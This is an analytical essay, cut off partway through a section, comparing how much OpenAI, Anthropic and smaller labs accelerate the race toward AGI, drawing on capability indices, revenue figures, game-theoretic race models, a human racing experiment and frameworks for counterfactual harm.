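# Comparing how much OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller AI labs add to the race towards AGI

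## The companies in the race and why people compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are openly trying to build it. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A frontier developer is a company whose best model (trained AI system) is at or close to the highest capability any company has reached. Race dynamics are the ways competition makes developers move faster, or take less care, than they otherwise would. Many people who worry about AGI think the race makes it more dangerous, but they disagree about which company has done most to speed up the race.

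There is no agreed test for AGI. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Astra had just scored 99.9% on a puzzle test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, but it needed special software to do so and scored 62.7% without it. The foundation cautioned that a maximum score on its puzzles does not prove general intelligence.

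The goal of the race is also vague. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists AGI, talent, the best models, test scores and recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human work. In June 2026, OpenAI predicted that recursive self-improvement would arrive by March 2028, while Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain, according to Daily Sabah. If it does arrive, a company might be able to turn a small lead into a large one, which gives companies a reason to compete hard for a lead of even a few weeks.

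### Where the companies came from

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with general intelligence as its goal, and Google bought the company in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly to keep Google from reaching AGI first and alone. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 and took large investments from Microsoft.

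Anthropic was founded in 2021. Its seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, often in senior posts, as Vox reported in 2023. They feared that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They also believed that useful safety research requires experiments on the most capable models, which they might have to build themselves. Vox asked whether this approach makes AI safer than it would otherwise be or only makes it more powerful.

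One could ask the same question about OpenAI, whose founders also started it to counter a developer they distrusted. Each time, people who worried about who would build AGI started another company to build it.

People from the older labs have kept starting new ones. Suleyman left to co-found Inflection AI in 2022. Musk started xAI in 2023, and former DeepMind and Meta researchers started Mistral AI the same year. Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. A former Anthropic researcher also co-founded the start-up Humans& in 2025.

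### What racing looks like

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made Google's investors fear for its search business. Google's chief executive then streamlined the leadership and consolidated work on its models, and the co-founder Sergey Brin resumed a day-to-day role, as Mint reported in *How Google finally leapfrogged rivals with new Gemini rollout*. On 18 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which led on most of the usual tests and put pressure on its rivals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within a week. Altman reportedly declared an internal "code red", and OpenAI fast-tracked a model codenamed Garlic, which it launched as GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, notes that OpenAI's previous model was then less than a month old.

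This is decent evidence that a rival's launch can lead a company to release its own model sooner. It is weaker evidence that competition brings AGI sooner or reduces safety testing, the two things critics care about most. A company can release a nearly finished model early without training the next one any sooner, and the episode doesn't show whether OpenAI cut any safety tests to meet the date.

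The pace has not slowed since. Daily Sabah reported that by June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models about every four to six weeks. In November, all three big American developers released flagship models within ten days of one another, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

### Where the developers stand in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index of capability, which roughly shows which companies have led. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, appeared in September 2024. From then until June 2026, thirteen of them set a new record on the index. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Google's two models held the record for 16 and 23 days.

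Anthropic took the record on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. That 0.8-point margin is well inside the index's error range and equals about three weeks of progress, since the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. Anthropic had also led for two spells in 2024, by about a point or less. When people say one company "leads" the race, the gap is usually about this size.

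The gaps were wider behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The last column below shows the time between the release of the first model from any company to reach a given score and the release of the model listed. It is calculated from Epoch AI's release dates and scores.

| Developer | Best model scored by early August 2026 | Released | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | 2 |
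| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 | 7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 7 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 150.2 | 9 |
| Mistral AI | Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | 16 |

Which companies count as frontier developers depends on how far behind the best models they can be. If the cut-off is three months, the frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If it is six months, Moonshot and Alibaba join them. The term "smaller lab" is imprecise for the same reason. It means a company that aims at AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) but has not had a model at the frontier. The term has little to do with company size, so it includes Meta, which is enormous. xAI is hard to classify because Grok 4 came within 0.6 points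 of the record in July 2025. Anyone who wants to excuse the smaller labs from criticism has to specify the cut-off they are using.

By late November 2026 the leading companies were close again. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic tied at about 174 on Epoch AI's index, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*. On a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had moved into first place with 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting. At the next setting down, the top models tie at 62, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Google claims third place on the Artificial Analysis index, with 61, in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

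The companies differ more in revenue than in test scores, though the revenue figures are less straightforward than they look. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its stock market filing, which The Tech Portal summarised in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI took in about $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Revenue at both companies grew by nearly half in one quarter.

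But the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was close to $50 billion at the end of September, while earlier reports had put it near $70 billion. A person familiar with the matter said the higher number included gross revenue from partnerships, to ease comparison with Anthropic, according to *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* in Hürriyet Daily News. A source in a separate Reuters report instead called $70 billion a projection for the end of the year. If the partnership explanation is right, the gap of $17 billion to $10 billion overstates Anthropic's lead. Google has no comparable figure because it sells much of its AI inside its office software and cloud services.

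Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83, and they closed the day at $97.17, WGCU reported. The company raised more than $107 billion, including a private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, in the largest stock market debut on record. At the offer price it was worth about $1.1 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion counting shares promised to staff. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027 and is raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

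According to its filing, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, against $132 billion of cash and short-term investments. It therefore needs fast growth, whatever its founders think about speed, though it has recently delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The filing also shows that Google, a direct rival, holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, so the two are not fully separate competitors. Commentators also disagree about which companies are in the race. Parekh sees a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI, while Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, thinks that OpenAI's losses leave Anthropic and Google as the two contenders.

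### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers in Oxford and donors who wanted to know which charities work best. Many of its members came to believe that advanced AI could kill or disempower everyone. EA became an early source of money and staff for AI safety, and some of that early money went to the AI companies. In 2023 Anthropic's four-person board included the lead AI governance grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement. The interim head of Effective Ventures, an EA foundation, was among the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to elect Anthropic directors. So if Anthropic or OpenAI made the world more dangerous, some of the movement's money and people helped. Members who count the lives their donations save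 can hardly avoid counting that harm too, or the benefit if the companies turn out to have made AI safer.

### Three decisions that turn on the comparison

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that sidelines its competitors. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, told Daily Sabah that both companies' talk of a slowdown sounded to him like marketing ahead of their share sales. Arguments over which company is worst can continue for years, but they become easier to resolve when someone has a decision to make.

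Some people compare the companies to decide where to work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 before his stock options vested. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Kim recounts in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. A researcher in his position needs to know how much they would add at each company compared with whoever would otherwise fill the job. The companies' total past contributions don't settle that, because a company that did more than any other to start the race could still be a place where one more safety researcher does a lot of good.

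**Whom to fund.** Funders compare labs to judge how much difference additional money would make. Anthropic had more than $130 billion even before its listing, so a small investor who buys its shares today, usually from another shareholder, barely affects what it can build. A first investment in a new lab may decide whether that lab exists. A small company can therefore matter more to funders than its place on Epoch AI's index would suggest.

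Some people compare the companies to decide which to criticise or regulate first. A critic wants to know which company would change course under pressure, and what its rivals would do next. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes, so public shareholders cannot outvote them, and a campaign aimed at those shareholders would have little force. A regulator, by contrast, can use a law to bind every developer in a country at once, which makes "someone else would have done it" a much weaker excuse.

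A single league table of blame will therefore mislead at least some of the people who consult it. The work behind all three answers is mostly the same, though, and it goes in this order:

1. Name the harm, and trace how one developer's acts change what the others do.
2. Choose the imagined world to compare against, and decide how to divide responsibility among companies that all contributed.
3. Gather the evidence on OpenAI, then on Anthropic, then on the smaller labs, and hold all of them to the same test.
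4. Follow the money and people that came from effective altruism, and count only what others would not have supplied.
5. Subtract the safety benefits and the restraint that each developer can fairly claim.
6. Put numbers on the result, change the assumptions, and see whether the ranking survives.

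## Naming the harm: how one developer changes what the others do

Critics of AI companies often call a launch "bad for race dynamics". The phrase covers several effects, such as pushing a rival to cut its safety tests and bringing AGI closer. Either of these can happen without the other. A published research result, for example, could bring AGI closer without leading anyone to cut a test.

After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, people worried about AI safety argued over whether the release had done harm. Riggs (2024), in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, thought they were mixing up different arguments and tried to replace the phrase "race dynamics" with what it meant. By Riggs's definition, a company worsens race dynamics if it leads another company either to test its models less before release or to move resources from alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue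 the goals people intend) to making models more capable.

Both meanings concern how careful a rival is. Riggs treated leaks of technical methods as a separate matter, and commenters on the post pointed out that a crowded market might pull in other companies. Adding the direct effect on the frontier and the effect on cooperation gives five channels through which one developer can change the race.

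| Channel | What changes | Possible unit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the frontier | The date on which any company first reaches a given capability | Months |
| Shrinking the leader's safety margin | How much a rival tests its models and spends on safety | Days of testing; share of computing power and staff |
| Drawing in entrants and capital | How many companies race, and with how much money | Dollars or computing capacity that would have gone elsewhere |
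| Leaking methods | How fast followers catch up | Months off a follower's lag |
| Making cooperation harder | The chance that developers or governments agree on limits | Percentage points, or months of expected delay |

### How each channel works

Moving the frontier is the simplest effect to measure. Claude Fable 5, for example, beat the previous record on Epoch AI's index by about three weeks of progress. If a rival was about to release an equally good model, Anthropic brought that level of capability forward by less than three weeks.

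The safety margin is harder to judge, because outsiders rarely see how a company decides that a model is ready. Riggs considered what OpenAI would cut if Claude 3 led it to release its next model three months early. OpenAI would be unlikely to cut training time, because it would want the new model to beat Claude 3, which left safety testing and product development. Riggs did not expect the next model to be catastrophic even if OpenAI tested it less, but worried that OpenAI might get used to testing less and still be doing so when it developed a dangerous model. However, a badly tested model might also embarrass OpenAI in public and make it more careful next time.

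Riggs doubted that Claude 3 would hurry OpenAI at all, partly because OpenAI had been relaxed enough to release GPT-4 on Pi Day (14 March). A commenter replied that Sam Altman would not tolerate a perception that Claude was better than ChatGPT, and that how much testing a model needs is subjective enough for a company under pressure to do less of it. Testing can therefore shrink without anyone breaking a rule. OpenAI's rush to release GPT-5.2 after Gemini 3 supports the commenter's view, at least on timing.

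On resources, Riggs thought a company would struggle to turn its alignment researchers into capability researchers, because the two groups have different skills and motives, and that outsiders would hear about it if one tried. A company can more easily choose where new hires and new chips go. A measure of this channel should therefore track where a company puts its new money and people after a rival's launch, since a safety team can stay the same size while the rest of the company triples.

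Competition between labs can raise or lower investment in AI. The commenters worried that Microsoft, Twitter and others would see a crowded market and spend more to get an advantage. But bhauth (2024), in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, points out that a company with a monopoly on the clearly best version of a world-changing technology would have a lot of pricing power. A close rival takes away much of that power, and if investors expect lower profits as a result, they could become less willing to fund the leader. This argument is reasonable in theory, but Anthropic's record listing shows that competition has not deterred investors, although nobody knows what a single dominant company would have raised.

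According to Riggs, a company's methods can leak when it publishes them or outsiders infer them by probing the model, when employees talk or leave for a rival, and when the company demonstrates a new ability, which shows everyone else that the ability is possible and worth pursuing. For instance, when OpenAI showed that a GPT model could fill in missing text, an outside researcher guessed that OpenAI might have done it by moving the middle of each training document to the end. Riggs's personal guess was that the total effect of leaks from Claude 3 was, at worst, three months of acceleration.

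A leader's progress also leaks to companies it never meant to help. A follower can distil a better model by training its own model on the better one's outputs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

Cooperation is the channel with the least data. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would make it much harder for the parties, presumably the United States and China, to cooperate on essential safety research. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Each new company near the frontier is another party that has to agree to a limit, and another competitor that opponents of the limit can cite. An act that cut the chance of a one-year slowdown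 by two percentage points would reduce the expected delay by about a week, but nobody can observe such a change in probability.

Quantities in these five units can't be added directly. To compare three weeks of acceleration with ten fewer days of testing, we need to know how much each one raises the probability of a catastrophe. Mathematical models of the race are attempts to make that link, each for one or two of the channels.

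### Racing by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models the safety margin in a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

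A team can therefore raise its score by up to one point if it drops all precautions. That matters little if μ is 10, because skill then usually decides the race, but if μ is close to 0, the most reckless team wins.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

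Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a successful rival. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. Below full safety, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, because each team is less likely to be the winner, whose safety level determines the risk of disaster.

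Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The best team always wins, and how safely it wins depends on its lead over the runner-up, which Armstrong and colleagues write as Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so s − Δ is about the most it can get from winning. If it stays back, it gets s × (1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader were any safer than that, the runner-up would gain by overtaking, so the leader settles at Δ/e.

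The table shows the probability of disaster from their formulas with μ and e both set to 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Adding more teams makes things worse in both columns, and so does giving teams more information about their rivals. A team has more reason to cut corners if it knows that a rival is close.

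Adding teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as teams join. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. When μ is low, extra teams raise the risk in this case too.

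AI companies are probably closest to the case where everyone knows everything, since they publish test scores within days of each other, though they can hide AI models they have not released. In the model's version of that case, with e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%. A company that halves the lead to 0.15 raises that probability to 85%. A company that joins in third place or lower does not change it, however reckless the company is. More teams raise the risk in the right-hand column only because a random new team may rank near the top.

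This result counts against the view that catching up with the leader is harmless. But it depends on the runner-up being willing to drop its own precautions to win. If the leader knew that the runner-up would never go below some high level of safety, the leader could be just as safe and still win. So a defender of a careful second-place company can accept the model's logic and dispute whether the assumption fits that company. The leader would also need to believe that the company would keep its precautions.

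The model has no calendar. Teams don't choose when to finish, so it can't tell us anything about acceleration.

### Racing by going faster

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does the opposite, letting labs choose their speed while their safety effort stays fixed. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, looks at a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a constant share of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

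Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for more months. With Gan's numbers, the learning outweighs the added exposure, so delay lowers the risk. But a lab has to cut its research a lot to get much delay. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.1, because computing power doubles every six months and a slower lab has more of it to use.

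Each lab tries to maximise this payoff:

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

(Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity.) The parts are:

- H is the cumulative hazard, the danger that builds up over the takeoff period, averaged over all N labs. The first term, e^(−H), is the probability that no catastrophe happens. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.
- T is the month in which the lab arrives at the end of the takeoff period, and r is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. The second term makes a later payoff worth less.
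- Π is a commercial prize that one lab wins, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth without the prize.

A lab's chance p of winning the prize depends on when it arrives relative to its rivals. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ (κ is kappa). Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

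Now consider a lab deciding whether to arrive one month sooner. Write V for the hazard that the industry avoids when all labs take one more month. One lab accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its own hurry adds only V/N. In return it gains r, because it gets its payoff sooner, and κ(N − 1)π/N, because its odds of winning the prize improve. The symbol π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, Π/(Π + NB). The lab stops speeding up when the extra hazard equals the gain. Multiply both sides by N and the condition is:

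V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month saves at least this much hazard. If a common rule set one speed for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, the hurdle would be just r. The labs would then count all of the hazard and have no reason to hurry for the prize, because one of them gets it at any speed.

With three labs π is 0.5, so the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. That is 33 times the 0.25% under a common rule. Gan keeps the prize at three times B and changes the number of labs:

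| | Hurdle per month | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Four labs reach a limit because 5% is reserved for safety, which leaves them only 95%. Adding a fifth lab does not change these figures further.

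In Gan's model, with three labs racing, one extra month for the whole industry would also lower the probability of catastrophe, from 75% to about 73%. This rough estimate applies only to months during the takeoff period, so we can't use it to work out, for example, how much the risk changed because a chatbot arrived months early in 2022.

Labs hurry both because the prize rewards speed and because each lab ignores most of the danger it creates for the others, and these two causes multiply each other. If Gan removes the reward for speed first, 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If Gan first makes each lab count its own hazard in full, removing the reward for speed accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%, and competition accounts for 91% of the gap only when the reward for speed is removed first.

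In the model, complete leaks would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up everyone equally. The result shows that the effect of openness depends on how complete it is. It is not an excuse for a company that publishes a method now and then, because real publications are late and partial, and they reach foreign rivals whom the model leaves out.

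Putting more computing power into safety helps less if labs keep racing. If every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety, racing labs would raise their capability research to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%. A common rule with the same share for safety would lower it to 4.1%. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan uses these figures to argue that the Accord will not slow the race because it doesn't limit speed.

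### When one lab slows down alone

Gan also holds one of the three labs at a low research share and lets the other two respond. This part of the model comes closest to showing how much one developer's choice matters.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three did the same | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
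| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

So if one lab nearly stops its capability research, the probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, from 75% to 57%, which is a lot for a single company. Most of that drop comes from the restrained lab itself becoming less dangerous. By Gan's formula, the probability would have been about 61% if the other two had stayed at 50%, so only about four of the 18 points come from rivals slowing down.

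Only those four points deserve the name "race dynamics", and even their sign could change under different assumptions. When N labs are nearly level and one slows a little, the others slow too if the ratio of the prize to B is above N(N − 2), and speed up if it is below. For three labs the threshold is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumes. If the prize were slightly smaller, a small slowdown by one lab would make its rivals speed up. With Gan's numbers, a larger slowdown makes them slow too.

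### What Gan's numbers depend on

Quoting the 53%, 75% and 81% as estimates of the danger from two, three and four companies would be a mistake, because the figures for three labs are mostly inputs. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18 months, the 75%, the three companies and a 40% risk under strict regulation. It offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that percentage.

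Nobody has measured κ or the size of the prize, and the results depend heavily on both. If a head start mattered half as much, three labs would put 8% into research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If the probability at full speed were 25%, the racing hurdle would be 1.7% a month, and racing would add 21 percentage points of risk compared with a common rule, instead of 69. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for AI catastrophe. Those are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable number should be higher. But if the full-speed probability is below about 11.8%, or a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three labs choose the assumed 50%.

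The labs in the model are identical, and each new one brings its own computing power. Real companies compete for the same chips, data centres and engineers, so a new company partly takes resources from the others. This could slow the leaders, or push all the companies to spend a smaller share of their resources on safety. Gan cites work by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, who find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

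A less obvious problem is that the hurdle rises from three labs to four only because of how Gan's main version divides the hazard. The private reward for arriving a month sooner, r + κ(N − 1)π/N, is 2.5% with two labs, 2.75% with three and 2.66% with four, so a fourth lab makes hurrying slightly less attractive. The main version keeps the industry's total hazard the same and divides it by four instead of three, which makes each lab feel responsible for less of it. Gan does this to separate the strategic effect from the extra danger of another lab, but a real company doesn't become less dangerous when another one opens.

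Gan also works through a version in which each lab's hazard stays fixed. The hurdle is then 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 8.0% with four, so a fourth lab no longer drives the others to the ceiling. In the cases Gan calculated, total risk still rises with each added lab, because something can go wrong at one more lab. This version seems the better guide for judging an actual newcomer. It suggests that beyond the third lab, a newcomer does harm mainly through its own dangerous work and very little by making the others race harder.

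### A small lab far behind

In Gan's model, all the labs start the takeoff period at the same time and with the same resources. This simplification is fair for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but poor for Mistral AI, whose best model in August 2026 was about 16 months behind the frontier.

Suppose we extend the model with a fourth lab that has the same payoff but stays 16 months behind three tied leaders. By Gan's contest formula, the fourth lab wins the prize about 9% of the time, but it reduces the leaders' reward for arriving a month sooner by less than 0.5%. If each lab's hazard is fixed, the newcomer would barely change how the leaders behave. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lab outside the top two has no effect.

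The small lab may still add to the race, because the calculation covers only its effect on the leaders' incentives to hurry. It leaves out the money the lab attracts to the field, the methods it publishes, the staff it trains who later join a leader, and the excuse it gives to opponents of regulation. Neither model lets the lab catch up, though that is often the whole reason investors fund it. A critic of small labs has to rely on these other effects, because the four-lab row of Gan's table doesn't support the case.

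### People racing in pairs

In both models, labs calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed what people do. They recruited 471 participants on the online platform Prolific. Many timed out or failed a comprehension test, and the main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. A player who chose it against a Safe opponent earned 2.4 units, while the opponent earned 0.6. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance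 of ending after each one.

The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. In the 10% group, which was added later, players chose it 64% of the time. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

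"Falling behind drives unsafe development" is too strong a title for the paper's finding, which comes from analyses the researchers chose after seeing these results. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, but it was 0.113 in a version that did not account for the player's first move. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimate went the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that combined all situations, falling behind did not make unsafe play more likely.

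The evidence that players copied each other is better. A player who had chosen Safe had roughly 80% higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But some pairs may just have been more reckless than others. In a second analysis that allowed each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the odds were only about a third higher, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

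Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition itself made people act less safely. It would have needed a comparison group that developed the technology alone. The results also may not carry over to companies. The players had only a few pounds at stake and about twenty minutes to spend, while companies have boards, regulators, reputations and employees who might resign, all of which could make them more careful. But a reckless player lost only their own winnings, whereas a company that causes a catastrophe harms mostly other people, which is a reason to expect it to take more risk than the players did.

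At best, then, the experiment makes it more plausible that a company will answer a rival's shortcut with one of its own. It doesn't give us a number to use for OpenAI or Anthropic. We would need the companies' own records to get one, showing how many days each model spent in safety testing, before and after a competitor's launch, and who decided the testing was enough.

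## Choosing the comparison world and dividing responsibility

The harm a company did is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in the comparison world, an imagined world without the company or act we want to measure. Even complete company records would not settle how large that harm was, because they cover only what happened. Two people who agree on every fact about a company can still disagree about its effect if one imagines that the company never existed and the other imagines that it stayed small.

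In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) judge harm against a default level of wellbeing. They think it reasonable to say that a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one, because the default is different there. They give no general recipe for choosing a default. They accept that reasonable people will choose differently, and think it helps to state the choice openly.

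### Four possible comparison worlds

Suppose three companies, O, A and S, are trying to build AGI. They loosely stand for OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller lab, but the numbers are invented. The table shows acceleration, meaning how many months earlier a given level of AI capability arrives than it would if none of the three existed.

| Companies that exist | Months of acceleration |
|---|---|
| O | 12 |
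| A | 9 |
| S | 1 |
| O and A | 16 |
| O and S | 13 |
| A and S | 10 |
| O, A and S | 17 |

O and A partly duplicate each other's work. Alone, O would add 12 months of progress and A would add 9. Together they add 16 months rather than 21, because five months of that progress would have happened with either one. S adds one month regardless of which other labs exist.

The obvious comparison is with a world where the company never existed. Without A, the acceleration falls from 17 months to 13, so A added four. This comparison also requires guessing where A's founders, investors and chips would have gone instead. Much of the dispute about a world without Anthropic is over that guess. If A's founders would have stayed at O and added two months of acceleration there, then A added only two months.

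We could also imagine that A existed but stayed behind the frontier. If it had added one month, as S does, the total would have been 14. A's decision to compete at the frontier then accounts for three of its four months. This comparison suits critics who object to the models a company built but not to its existence.

Closing A today would not undo the months it has already added. It could change only the months still to come, and O might reduce that effect by hiring A's staff and renting its data centres. A company's past total is therefore a poor guide to the benefit of closing it.

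Finally, all the developers that follow the same reasoning might stop. If O, A and S each continue only because the others would, then none of them would race in a world where nobody accepted that reason, and all 17 months would disappear. No single company can bring this about, though a law or an agreement might.

### Which options count

Companies sometimes defend building a dangerous technology by comparing only two options, building it themselves or leaving it to someone more careless. Beckers and colleagues analyse a case with the same structure. A self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, which injures the driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him much more severely. By their definition the car harmed Bob, but it did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. The manufacturer can therefore argue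 that the harm was justified.

Bob replies that the car had a third option. It could have alerted him, and he would have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, the car did strictly harm him. A critic of an AI company can likewise name an option the company left out, such as doing safety research on other companies' models. The disagreement is then about whether that option would have worked, which evidence can help answer.

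Another way to set the baseline is to choose a default action. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) takes this approach, and by its definition anyone who takes the default action does no harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor can prescribe the standard drug and still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. If the default for AI labs is whatever the industry normally does, and every company races, then no company can do harm by racing. *Counterfactual harm* can avoid this result because it also allows the default to be what someone has an obligation to do, even if they usually don't do it.

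### Three ways to divide the 17 months

Once we have a comparison world, we still have to decide how to share out an effect that several companies produced together.

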